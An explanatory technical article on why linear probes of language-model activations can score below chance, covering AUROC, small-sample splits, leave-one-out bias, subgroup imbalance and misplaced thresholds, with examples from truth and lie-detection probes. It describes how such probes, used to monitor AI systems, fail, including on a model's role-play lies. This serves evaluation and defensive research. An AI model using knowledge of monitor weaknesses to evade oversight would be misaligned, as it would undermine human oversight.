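# Why a linear probe can score below chance, and how subgroup imbalance inverts its predictions

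## Linear probes, chance level and what a score below it means

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal numbers of a language model. It predicts some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. Probes take little compute, and their predictions do not depend on what the model writes, so they have become a common tool in interpretability (the study of how neural networks compute) and in the monitoring of AI systems. However, they often transfer badly to new data. A probe that classifies one set of statements almost perfectly may do no better than a coin flip on another, and occasionally it does worse, labeling most true statements false and most false ones true.

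### Activations and two ways to fit a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for each token. To build a truth probe, a researcher runs the model on statements with known labels and stores one activation per statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with short factual claims, such as that a given city is in a given country. They used LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, and took the layer 15 activation over each statement's final punctuation mark, because their earlier experiments showed that this position influences whether the model goes on to output "TRUE" or "FALSE".

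A linear probe computes a score, w·x + b, from an activation x and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The weight vector w is the probe direction, and it alone determines how the probe ranks examples. The bias b sets the threshold.

The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression. It converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and penalises each training example by −log p if its label is positive and by −log(1 − p) if it is negative. Training lowers the average penalty in small steps. With labels y coded as 1 and 0, each example moves w by an amount proportional to (y − p)x, so a positive example with a low p moves w towards its own activation, and a negative example with a high p moves w away from its own. Most researchers add a term that keeps w short. A score of zero corresponds to p = ½, so zero is the natural cut-off. *Linear Probes Transfer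 from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which applies probes to unsafe requests, describes that cut-off as a default that was not validated on any data.

A difference-in-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, needs no optimisation. It sets w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the mean activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. The threshold can go halfway between the two projected means, as in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering.

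Difference-in-means and logistic regression can give different directions. Suppose that true statements exceed false ones by one unit on each of two coordinates, and that the second coordinate has four times the noise variance of the first. Difference-in-means gives w = (1, 1). Logistic regression gives the noisier coordinate less weight and ends up near (1, 0.25). In general, the logistic regression direction approaches Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance within each class. Marks and Tegmark prove that this direction and the formula match given unlimited data and equal covariances. On the larger models they tested, the two kinds of probe transferred to new datasets about equally well.

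Accuracy on the training data is almost useless for judging either probe. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354 statements, and an activation in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 coordinates. When there are more coordinates than examples, some w and b will almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Researchers therefore score probes on held-out examples. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), for instance, fits a separate logistic probe at every layer of a model to detect errors in text, and keeps the layer with the best average score on held-out fifths of the data.

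### Three scores and their chance levels

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half.

Suppose a probe gives two positives scores of 1.2 and −0.3, and three negatives scores of 0.5, −0.8 and −1.1. The positive scores higher in five of the six positive–negative pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. At a threshold of zero, the probe labels three of the five examples correctly, so its accuracy is 60% and its balanced accuracy is (½ + ⅔)/2, or 58%. Adding 5 to every score leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but the probe then labels every example positive and its accuracy drops to 40%. Reversing the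 sign of every original score lowers AUROC to 0.17.

"Chance" means different things for these scores once the labels are uneven. On a test set with 80% negatives, three ways of guessing without looking at the activations give:

| Guessing rule | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Always "negative" | 80% | 50% | 0.5 |
| "Negative" at random, 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | 0.5 |

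An accuracy of 60% on such a set is better than a coin flip but much worse than always guessing the majority label, and it does not by itself show whether the probe's ranking is right or reversed. Balanced accuracy and AUROC each have the same chance level whatever the mix of labels. Of the two, only AUROC does not depend on the decision threshold, so an AUROC below 0.5 is the clearest sign of a reversed ranking.

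### Why a score below chance needs explaining

If activations carry no information about the label, any probe should score 50% on average on balanced test data. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found this in simulations on pure Gaussian noise, where a plain split into training and test data gave no deviation from the theoretical chance level at any sample size. If the activations do carry information, and the training and test examples are large independent samples from one distribution, the probe should score above 50%.

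A linear probe can score below chance for several reasons. The test set may be small and the low score due to an unlucky draw. The training and test data may depend on each other, as they do when a researcher splits one small dataset into parts. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) studied below-chance rates in small samples with weak effects in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*. The probe may also rank the examples correctly but have a misplaced threshold. Or its weight vector w may point the wrong way for the test data, because a feature that correlated positively with the label in training correlates negatively with it in the test data.

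A probe with an AUROC of 0.2 separates the classes exactly as well as one with 0.8, and negating w converts one into the other. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* reports some below-chance forecasts and treats them as an absence of skill. That is the right judgment of their practical value, because accuracy on the training data was well above 0.5 and the forecaster had no way to know before the outcome that the prediction should be flipped, but it doesn't explain why the prediction was reversed.

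### Ruling out sampling error

Suppose a test set has 50 true and 50 false statements, and a probe labels 40 of the 100 correctly. Guessing would get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, so the probe's score is two standard deviations below the mean. Guessing scores 40 or lower about 2.8% of the time. If the probe labels 400 of 1,000 statements correctly, its accuracy is still 40%, but the standard deviation is now 15.8 and the score is 6.3 standard deviations below the mean. Guessing would score that low less than once in a billion attempts.

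Such calculations are routine in studies of brain recordings, which often have small test sets. For 200 trials, *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* reports that accuracy must exceed 56%, 58% or 61% to be significant at the 0.05, 0.01 or 0.001 level. By symmetry, it must fall below 44%, 42% or 39% to be significantly below chance. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity in Patients* uses the formula z = (H − C)/√(C(N − C)/N), where H is the number correct, N is the number of trials and C is the number expected by chance, which the study sets to the size of the larger class. This makes it harder to show that a classifier works, but far too easy to claim that its predictions are inverted. If 80 of 100 examples are negative, a probe that gets 60 right has z = −5, even though a fair coin would get only 50 right on average.

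The number of tests also matters. The same study compared 14 accuracies, and correcting for this raised its threshold from 167 to 175 correct out of 300. Probe papers often report a score for every pairing of training set and test set. With 40 such scores, each from 100 statements, guessing would produce about one of 40% or lower.

If a probe's scores do not separate the classes, the standard deviation of AUROC is √((P + N + 1)/(12PN)), with P positives and N negatives. An AUROC of 0.40 is 1.7 standard deviations below 0.5 with 50 of each and 5.5 below with 500 of each. Current papers more often give a bootstrap interval, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does. The researcher redraws the test examples many times with replacement, recomputes AUROC each time and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. An interval wholly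 below 0.5 makes an unlucky test set an unlikely explanation if the examples are independent. A thousand statements that rephrase a hundred facts ten times each are equivalent to something closer to a hundred independent examples. The interval also reflects only variation in the test sample. If the training data barely determined w, the probe may have learned a reversed direction by chance, which retraining on fresh samples would reveal.

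### Flipped labels and arbitrary signs

Label coding is one of two bookkeeping causes of a flip. A truth dataset usually codes true statements as 1, while a deception dataset may code lies as 1. If a probe is trained on one and tested on the other without recoding the labels, its AUROC becomes one minus the value it would have with matching labels.

The other is specific to unsupervised probes, which train without labels. The best known method is contrast-consistent search, introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). For each yes–no question, it builds one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". It subtracts the mean activation of each kind of text so that the probe cannot rely on the answer word itself. It then looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two texts, p⁺ and p⁻, sum to one, with at least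 one of them close to zero. The penalty for the first requirement is (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², which stays the same when the signs of w and b are reversed, because each p becomes 1 − p. The original penalty for the second requirement also stays the same whenever the pair sums to one, and the version in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) does so in every case. Training therefore finds an axis but does not determine which end means "true".

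Burns and colleagues scored each test set under both possible labelings and reported the better accuracy. Their reported accuracy therefore cannot fall below 50%, and random guessing would average slightly more than that, about 52% on 400 questions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) instead flipped the probe's weights if its AUROC was below 0.5 on labelled validation data, and in their main transfer tests they did this only on the distribution the probe came from. Their rule is better for studying inversion because, once the source data have fixed the probe's sign, a score below 0.5 on new data reflects a real difference in sign between the two datasets.

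### When the Gaussian formula gives a score below one half

A short formula ties AUROC to the geometry of the probe. Consider one subgroup of the data, meaning examples that share some attribute other than the label, such as all statements that contain "not". Let δ be its class difference, the mean activation of its positives minus the mean activation of its negatives, and suppose that both classes are Gaussian with covariance Σ. Draw one positive and one negative at random and subtract their scores. The threshold term b cancels. What remains is Gaussian with mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, because the variances of two independent draws add. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

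AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. If the average scores of the two classes lie one within-class standard deviation apart, AUROC is Φ(0.71) = 0.76 when they are in the right order and 0.24 when they are reversed. The denominator is always positive and Φ(0) = ½, so AUROC falls below 0.5 exactly when w·δ is negative.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove a slightly more general version, in which the two class covariances may differ and Σ is their average. Only the scores need to be Gaussian. This assumption held fairly well in the three language models they tested, where 73% of the score distributions had a skewness within ±0.5, and the measured AUROCs lay mostly on the predicted curve. If the scores are strongly skewed, the sign of w·δ could in principle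 disagree with the ranking, but only when the two classes overlap heavily.

In a difference-in-means probe, w is the difference between the class means in the training data. If the test data has the same difference δ, then w·δ is the squared length of δ, which cannot be negative. The probe's predictions can invert only if the angle between the training and test differences is more than 90 degrees.

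### Class imbalance and subgroup imbalance

Class imbalance means unequal numbers of positive and negative labels, while subgroup imbalance means unequal numbers of different kinds of example. Subgroup imbalance can be severe even when the labels are evenly split. BCCN Munich's *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data* makes the related point that similar trials, such as those from one session or one person, form subclasses within each class, and that classifiers are sensitive to these subclasses.

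Suppose a test set has 900 affirmative and 100 negated statements, with half of each kind true and half false. If a probe gets 95% of the affirmative statements right and 20% of the negated ones, its overall accuracy is 87.5%. Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal the failure on negated statements, because it averages over the true and false labels. If the errors fall equally on both labels, it is also 87.5%. Pooled AUROC is even less sensitive to the negated statements. The 500 true and 500 false statements form 250,000 true-false pairs, and only 2,500 of these, or 1%, consist of two negated statements. A completely reversed ranking within that subgroup therefore has little effect on the pooled score, and is easy to miss unless the subgroup's AUROC is computed separately.

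## Below-chance scores caused by splitting a small dataset

A random split can push a probe's score well below chance even when the activations contain nothing about the label. This happens when the whole dataset is balanced, for instance so that half the statements about each country are true. If the training set gets more than its share of the true statements about India, the test set must get more than its share of the false ones. A probe that learns to associate India with truth will then do worse than guessing on the test set.

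### Probes on a scrambled language model

Marks (2024) ran into this problem while studying whether language models linearly represent the exclusive-or (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of the two is true. He described the work in an AI Alignment Forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* He used two datasets from *The Geometry of Truth*, a paper he co-authored. The cities dataset has about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand," and neg_cities contains their negations. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each statement, ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B, and trained logistic regression probes to detect the name, the word "not", and whether the statement was true. He trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the remaining 20%, which comes to about 2,400 training and 600 test statements.

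As a control, Marks repeated the experiment on a "reset" copy of the model, in which he shuffled the weights of every parameter along its last dimension. Shuffling erases what the model learned but keeps many of the basic statistics of its weights. Probes could still detect the name and the word "not", because even a scrambled network gives the same token the same embedding every time, but they could not detect truth. Some of the test accuracies on the reset network were below 50%, and readers asked how that could happen.

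They objected that a probe trained with any reasonable loss should score at least 50% on a two-way classification. Even if the activations were pure noise, a probe with large, independent datasets should learn to predict the more common label every time, which would score at least 50%.

Marks replied that fitting a truth probe to the reset network was probably like fitting one to random data. With 5,120 weights and about 2,400 training statements, the probe could easily fit chance correlations in the training set, such as a surplus of true statements containing "India". Because "India" and truth were uncorrelated in the full dataset, a correlation in the training set meant the opposite correlation in the test set. He conceded that he had never considered that an 80/20 split of a small dataset could make the two parts dependent. The reader he was answering agreed with him.

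### Ten statements about India

Suppose a dataset has 10 statements about India, 5 of them true, and a random split holds out 2. The probe has learned only which label was more common among the 8 India statements in training. It predicts that label, or picks one at random if there is a tie.

There are 45 ways to choose the 2 held-out statements. In 20 of them, both have the same label. If both are true, the training set has 3 true and 5 false statements about India, so the probe predicts "false" twice and gets both wrong. If both are false, it predicts "true" twice and again gets both wrong. In the other 25 cases, one held-out statement is true and one is false. The training set is then tied at 4 each, and the probe gets half right on average. Its expected accuracy is

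(4/9) × 0 + (5/9) × ½ = 5/18 ≈ 28%.

The effect weakens as the number of statements per country grows. With 100 statements about India and 20 held out, the same probe would average about 42%, and with 1,000 statements and 200 held out, about 47%. Adding more countries does not weaken the effect. A dataset with 150 countries and 10 statements for each still gives an expected accuracy of 28%, and the result looks far more statistically significant because the test set is much larger. The tests for sampling error in the previous section would therefore correctly reject chance as the explanation, but they would not identify the real cause.

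A real probe spreads its weight over city names, country names and whatever else the activations encode, instead of only tallying labels by country. The 28% is therefore an illustration, not a prediction for Marks's data. But the error goes in the same direction for any word that appears equally often in true and false statements.

This argument requires the balance to be exact, or close to it. If an independent coin flip had determined the label of each statement about India, a surplus of true statements in the training set would be unrelated to the test labels, and the probe would average 50% accuracy. Blaming small datasets or 80/20 splits in general is therefore a little too broad. Randomly splitting independent draws produces two independent parts, however small, which is why the pure-noise simulations in the previous section showed no deviation from chance.

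The statements in Marks's datasets were not drawn independently. China has a disproportionate number of large cities, and he had been careful to stop a probe from using the word "China" as a sign of truth. Adding the negations also balances every name exactly, because each true statement about a city and country then has a false counterpart about the same pair. This balancing is good practice and prevents a probe from scoring above chance by counting words, but a probe that counts words can then score below chance if the data is split at random.

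### A statement in training and its negation in the test set

The negations probably also lower the score more directly, though Marks did not measure this and it is an inference from how the two datasets fit together.

"The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and "The city of Bangkok is not in Thailand" differ by one word and have opposite labels. In a scrambled network, which doesn't represent truth, their activations should be similar. We can write the first activation as s and the second as s + u, where s reflects the shared words and u the effect of "not". If only the first statement is in the training set, logistic regression moves w towards s, because the label is positive. That raises w·s, which is part of both statements' scores, so the probe becomes more likely to label the negation true, although it is false. If both statements are in the training set, their effects on w along s roughly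 cancel. The net effect along s therefore comes mainly from pairs that the split separates, and each of these pairs pushes the score of its test statement towards the wrong label.

If Marks chose the 80% for training separately in each dataset, then of the 1,500 pairs, about 960 would be entirely in training, 60 entirely in the test set, and 480 split between them. So 480 of the 600 test statements would have a near-copy in training with the opposite label. A probe that got all of these wrong and guessed on the other 120 would score 10%. If he instead held out the same rows of both datasets, no pair would be split and the problem would not arise. In the intact model, the activations also contain a strong signal about truth, which can easily outweigh the memorised words.

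Training a probe only on cities and testing it on neg_cities splits every pair between the training and test sets. Tests of transfer from affirmative to negated statements can therefore have the same problem if they use the same cities in both sets.

### Why exact balance gives 0% under leave-one-out

Cross-validation splits a dataset into parts called folds. For each fold, it trains a new classifier on all the other folds and tests that classifier on the remaining one. In leave-one-out cross-validation, every fold is a single example. Researchers use this method for small datasets because it keeps almost all of the data for training.

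Exact balance lowers scores the most in leave-one-out cross-validation. For example, on a dataset of 50 true and 50 false statements, a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the more common training label gets all 100 wrong. When a true statement is held out, the training set has 49 true and 50 false statements, so the classifier predicts "false", and when a false statement is held out, it predicts "true".

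A difference-in-means probe can do the same through its direction. Suppose that the positive and negative examples in the full dataset have exactly the same mean activation, m, and that there are n of each. Hold out a positive example x. The mean of the remaining positives is m − (x − m)/(n − 1), because removing x shifts the mean away from x. The mean of the negatives is still m, so the probe direction is

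w = −(x − m)/(n − 1).

This points from x towards m. Relative to m, the held-out example scores w·(x − m) = −‖x − m‖²/(n − 1), which is negative, while the threshold halfway between the two projected training means is slightly positive. The probe therefore wrongly predicts "negative". It also gets every held-out negative wrong, by the same argument with the signs reversed. Its accuracy is 0% for any n and any number of coordinates, as long as no example lies exactly at m.

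With independent data, the two class means always differ by chance. The held-out example contributes to that difference in the direction that favours classifying it correctly, which on average offsets the shift caused by removing it. Balancing the dataset eliminates the chance difference and leaves only the shift.

### Counterbalanced experiments in brain imaging

Neuroscientists met this problem before probe researchers did, because they balance their experiments by design. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, give an example with two experimental conditions, A and B, and four recording runs. Each run has one trial of each condition. The brain may respond differently to the first and second trial of a run regardless of the condition, so the experimenter puts A first in two runs and B first in the other two. This is called counterbalancing. Suppose that the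 conditions really make no difference, and that the measurement is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second one:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

A t-test, which compares the two means, correctly finds no difference. Suppose a classifier is trained on runs 2 to 4 and tested on run 1. A averages 16.7 in the training runs and B averages 13.3, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In run 1, A is 10 and B is 20, so it misclassifies both. The same happens whichever run the experimenter holds out, so the accuracy is 0%.

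Görgen and colleagues call this a "design–analysis mismatch". Counterbalancing cancels the effect of trial order over all four runs, but cross-validation never trains on all four. Adding runs does not remove the problem. With 40 runs, the training means would be about 15.1 and 14.9 instead of 16.7 and 13.3, but still in the wrong order, so without noise the accuracy would still be 0%. According to the paper, adding subjects does not simply solve the problem either, and only a substantial increase in the number of data points per run would help. In Marks's experiment, the country corresponds to trial order and truth to the condition.

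The usual control analysis can miss the mismatch. An experimenter who gets 0% accuracy might use a t-test to compare reaction times, which could also depend on trial order, between A and B. The t-test would find no difference, just as it found none in the brain data, and the experimenter would wrongly rule out trial order as the cause. Görgen and colleagues therefore recommend applying the same analysis used on the main data to the control data, to each design variable alone, and to simulated data with no effect.

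A researcher can easily test whether the split alone can produce a below-chance score for a truth probe. The test replaces each activation with a list of ones and zeros marking which city and country names appear in the statement, and keeps the same split, regression and scoring method. If the dataset is balanced, these lists contain no information about truth, so an accuracy well below 50% would show that the split alone can produce a below-chance score.

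### "Anti-learning" datasets

Some machine learning researchers treat reproducible below-chance accuracy on unseen data as a property of certain datasets, which they call anti-learning. The simplest example is the exclusive-or of two inputs. The cases (0, 1) and (1, 0) are positive, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are negative. Both classes have the mean (½, ½), so the result above applies. If (0, 0) is held out, the only remaining negative is (1, 1), so the difference-in-means direction is (−½, −½). Smaller inputs then get higher scores, and the probe wrongly labels (0, 0) positive.

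Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin (2020), in *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets*, tested larger versions. Two of their datasets combine eight binary variables through repeated exclusive-ors, which gives 256 rows, half of them positive. The third is a Hadamard matrix, a table of 1s and −1s in which any two columns agree in exactly half of the rows, with the last column as the label. They ran three classifiers using cross-validation with between 4 and 256 folds, and all three scored above 50% on their training data. On held-out data, neither naive Bayes, which treats the variables as independent within each class, nor a support vector machine ever exceeded 50%, and naive Bayes scored 0% on all three datasets under leave-one-out. A small neural network scored over 90% with few folds but fell well below 50% as the number of folds grew.

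Truth in the combined cities and neg_cities data is an exclusive-or. A statement is true if the city is in the named country or the sentence contains "not", but not both. A probe limited to the words of a statement therefore has much the same problem as these classifiers.

Roadknight and colleagues point out that inverting the predictions of Naive Bayes could make them right 100% of the time. That works because their tables contain every possible row, or every row of a fixed matrix, so there is no new data on which the inverted classifier could fail. With statements about cities, by contrast, a probe that associates India with truth because of an accident of the split should score about 50% on a fresh, balanced set of statements about India, and so should its inverse. Inverting the probe raises its score only on the held-out part of the original dataset.

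*Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* (Roadknight, Aickelin and colleagues, 2013) also claims to find anti-learning in medical data. The task was to distinguish stage 2 from stage 3 tumours in a dataset of 462 patients. Across five algorithms and three sets of attributes, accuracy averaged 46.7% with ten-fold cross-validation, 45.7% with five-fold, and 42.8% when tested on a random third of the patients, although accuracy on training data was 80–98%. Inverting the predictions gave 55–60%. The paper attributes the below-chance accuracy to a sparse sample of a complicated relationship that resembles an exclusive-or.

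The evidence is weak. Even if all 462 patients had been at stage 2 or 3, the accuracy of random guessing would have a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so 46.7% is only 1.4 standard deviations below 50%. The fifteen scores behind each average come from the same patients, so they are not independent. The 55–60% figure comes from choosing the best inverted algorithm after seeing the test scores, with no test on new patients.

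### Pooled scores from many small folds

Leave-one-out can give a below-chance AUROC even when nobody has balanced the features. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, trace this to the label counts. Let μ be the share of positives among N examples. Holding out a positive leaves a training set in which the share of positives is (μN − 1)/(N − 1), and holding out a negative leaves a share of μN/(N − 1). With 50 positives among 100 examples, these shares are 49.5% and 50.5%. A classifier with no useful features tends to predict a probability close to the training share, so held-out positives tend to get slightly lower scores than held-out negatives. If it predicts exactly the training share, every positive scores below every negative and the AUROC is 0.

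AUROC compares pairs of scores, and the bias b cancels only when both scores come from the same probe. In leave-one-out, every score comes from a different probe with its own b, which follows the training share. AUROC can therefore depend on b even though it does not depend on the threshold.

Austin and colleagues generated random features and random labels, for which a fair test should give an AUROC of 0.5. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights averaged 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose predictions follow the training set's class balance less closely, averaged 0.48. On 49 real datasets, logistic regression had a median AUROC of 0.74 under leave-one-out and 0.81 after a correction. The correction raised several datasets from 0 to at least 0.4, mostly on hard tasks where the features carried little information about the labels. On published biomedical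 models that already worked well, it added only 0.005 to 0.021.

The effect also tends to make leave-one-out favour penalties that are too weak, because a stronger penalty keeps w shorter and so leaves b with more influence on the score. Using leave-one-out to choose the penalty for a probe on a few dozen examples could therefore result in a probe that overfits.

Larger folds reduce the problem but don't always eliminate it. Austin and colleagues measured how well the share of positive examples in the training set predicts the held-out labels, using the negative of that share as the score. On random datasets of 250–300 examples, the AUROC was 1.00 with one example held out and still 0.55 with 100 held out.

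Label counts cannot explain much of what Marks saw. He used a single split, so all the test scores for a given label came from one probe. A classifier that always predicted the more common training label would average about 48.5% on 600 statements held out from a balanced 3,000. Scores far below 50% must come from something that varies within the dataset, such as countries or pairs.

### Splits that remove the effect

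A reader of Marks's post suggested drawing both the training set and the test set from the full dataset with replacement, for example 500 training and 100 test statements from each of cities and neg_cities. Each test statement is then drawn from the same 1,500 statements, independently of the training set. The reader acknowledged that this causes leakage, since a test statement has about a 28% chance of also being among the 500 training draws, where the probe can memorize it. The leakage is acceptable for checking whether the split caused a below-chance score, but not for measuring how well the probe detects truth.

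Marks instead reran the probes on 10,000 new inputs. Each consisted of random text generated by LLaMA-13B, followed by either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely, then "true" or "false", and finally "banana" or "shed". He presented this as a sanity check that accuracies far below 50% do not occur with a larger dataset. The result supports his explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because he also changed the kind of text and the labels. The new inputs also had no matched negations and no list of countries balanced by truth. A better-controlled test would keep the cities data and change only the split.

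The comparison below applies each option to the 10 statements about India. As before, the probe predicts the more common training label for India, and guesses if neither label is more common.

| Test set | Labels for India in training | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two statements at random | 5 to 3 against the test labels, or 4 to 4 | 28% |
| One statement at a time | 5 to 4 against the test label | 0% |
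| One true and one false statement | 4 to 4 | 50% |
| All ten statements | None | 50% |
| Drawn with replacement, separately from training | Unrelated to the test labels | 50% |
| New, balanced statements about India | 5 to 5 | 50% |

Holding out whole entities, such as every statement about India, is often the best choice for truth probes, since it also tests whether the probe works on countries it has never seen. In the combined cities and neg_cities data, keeping each statement on the same side of the split as its negation is enough to balance the labels for every city and country, because the two statements contain the same names and have opposite labels.

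The third row of the table is stratification by entity and label. Stratifying by label alone is not enough. In the brain-imaging example, every held-out run had one trial of each condition, and the accuracy was still 0%. To balance trial order in the training data as well, the experimenter would have to hold out two runs at a time, one with A first and one with B first.

Stratification must also be exact. Austin and colleagues held out five examples at a time and matched the overall share of positives in each test set as closely as possible. The average AUROC was 0.50 when that share was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, which five examples can match exactly, but below 0.45 when it was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Their correction for leave-one-out avoids this restriction by also dropping a random training example whose label is the opposite of the held-out example's, so every training set has the same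 share of positives. In the India example, the dropped statement would also have to be about India. If the held-out statement is true, dropping a false one leaves 4 true and 4 false.

Stratification and rebalancing only work for attributes the researcher has thought of. Statements about cities also differ in length, tokens and the city's region, and a probe with thousands of weights can use any of these differences. Using an independently collected test set does not require the researcher to list these attributes.

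## Correct ranking with a misplaced threshold

A probe can rank every example correctly and still mislabel most of them. Suppose a test set has 80 true statements with scores between −5 and −3, and 20 false ones with scores between −9 and −7. AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of zero the probe labels everything false, so its accuracy is 20%. Any threshold between −7 and −5 would give 100%.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) reports a similar case. The probe reads a video-language model's activations and predicts whether the video window shown so far is "ready", meaning that it contains the evidence needed to answer a question. They trained the probe on one benchmark, where 69% of the windows were ready, and applied it unchanged to another, where 13.1% were. Its AUROC there was 0.75, but it classified 99.3% of the windows as ready, so its accuracy was 13.8%.

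Accuracy can only fall this far if the labels are uneven. Let m be the share of positives at or below the threshold and c the share of negatives at or below it. Balanced accuracy is then (1 − m + c)/2. Every pair of a positive below the threshold and a negative above it is in the wrong order, so 1 − AUROC is at least m(1 − c), which is never less than m − c. It follows that

balanced accuracy ≥ AUROC/2.

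If AUROC is 0.95, balanced accuracy is at least 47.5% at any threshold. It is at least 50% if the two classes' scores are Gaussian with equal variance and the positive class has the higher mean. If balanced accuracy is below 25%, AUROC must be below 0.5.

### The optimal intercept and class imbalance

Suppose both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, and that π₁ and π₀ are the shares of positives and negatives. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an activation x is positive are log(π₁/π₀) plus the log of the ratio of the two class densities. The quadratic term xᵀΣ⁻¹x appears in both densities and cancels. What remains is w·x + b, with

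w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

b = −½ w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻) + log(π₁/π₀)

The first term of b puts the threshold halfway between the two projected class means. The second moves it towards the mean of the rarer class, so the probe predicts the common label more often. The class shares do not appear in w, so in this model class imbalance in the training data moves the threshold but leaves the direction unchanged. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) points out that a difference-in-means probe with a midpoint threshold is the special case in which Σ is the identity matrix. Such a probe also leaves out the log term, which amounts to assuming equal class shares.

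For example, take a single coordinate on which positives average +1 and negatives −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. AUROC is 0.92 whatever the threshold. The optimal cut-off on this coordinate is −½ log(π₁/π₀), which gives:

| Positives in training | Cut-off | Accuracy, 50% positives in test | Accuracy, 10% positives in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 90% | −1.10 | 72% | 51% |
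| 99% | −2.30 | 55% | 19% |

The result is exact only for this model with unlimited data. In practice, penalizing large weights or having very few examples from one class can also change the direction.

### A subgroup shifted along the probe direction

A threshold can also be right for most of the data and wrong for one subgroup. Suppose the activations of negated statements are those of affirmative statements plus a constant vector v. Every negated statement's score then shifts by w·v, while the class difference within the subgroup and its AUROC stay the same. Training on affirmative statements alone does nothing to keep w·v small.

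Let true affirmative statements score +2 on average and false ones −2, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of zero. The AUROC within each subgroup is 0.998. The accuracy on negated statements depends on the shift and on how many of them are false:

| Shift w·v | Accuracy, half of negated statements false | Accuracy, one fifth false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| −2 | 75% | 60% |
| −3 | 58% | 33% |
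| −6 | 50% | 20% |

With a shift of −6, the probe labels almost every negated statement false, so its accuracy is about the share that are false. A probe can therefore rank a subgroup almost perfectly and still have an accuracy of 20% on it, which looks like an inversion.

An offset can push the pooled AUROC below 0.5. Suppose the two subgroups are equally large, the shift is −6, and 80% of the negated statements are true but only 20% of the affirmative ones. Then 64% of all true–false pairs consist of a true negated statement, with an average score of −4, and a false affirmative one, with an average of −2. The probe ranks only 8% of these pairs correctly. Its AUROC is 0.998 within each subgroup, but its pooled AUROC is 0.41. The pooled AUROC would be 0.77 if the labels were balanced in both subgroups. A researcher should therefore compute AUROC within each subgroup before concluding that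 a ranking is reversed.

### Two failure modes in truth probes

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) examined the errors of truth probes on LLaMA3-8B and found both threshold errors and direction errors. Their method, TTPD, first estimates a truth direction and then fits a threshold.

In the first failure mode, the direction still separated true statements from false ones, but almost all the misclassified statements in a dataset had the same label. TTPD misclassified about 200 of the 1,496 statements in the cities dataset. All the misclassified statements were false, such as "The city of Bijie is in Indonesia," and the AUROC was 1.0. The bias had been learned from other datasets and did not fit this one. Accuracy was still about 87%, far above chance, because the threshold was only slightly off. The same failure occurred on negated statements about cities and about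 Spanish words.

In the second mode, the direction itself separated the statements poorly. This happened with affirmative and negated statements about where inventors lived, and probably with the more varied scientific facts.

Bürger and colleagues also tested the probes on 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies that the model gave in role-play, for example as an estate agent selling a house with termites. TTPD's direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 1.00, but TTPD still misclassified about eight replies, six to eight of them lies. Logistic regression had an AUROC of about 0.86 and misclassified about 22, roughly 16 of them lies. Both a badly set bias and a poor direction caused errors in each method, but the bias was more often the cause with TTPD and the direction more often with logistic regression.

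They hypothesise that logistic regression suffers from learning the direction and the bias at the same time. A direction learned separately seems to generalise better, but a good bias is then harder to find. A plausible reason is that mean activations differ between topics. TTPD subtracts each dataset's mean before estimating the direction w, so these differences cannot affect it. Logistic regression with a single bias has to find one cut-off for all the training topics, and it can tilt w to align their averages, even if the tilted direction works less well on new data.

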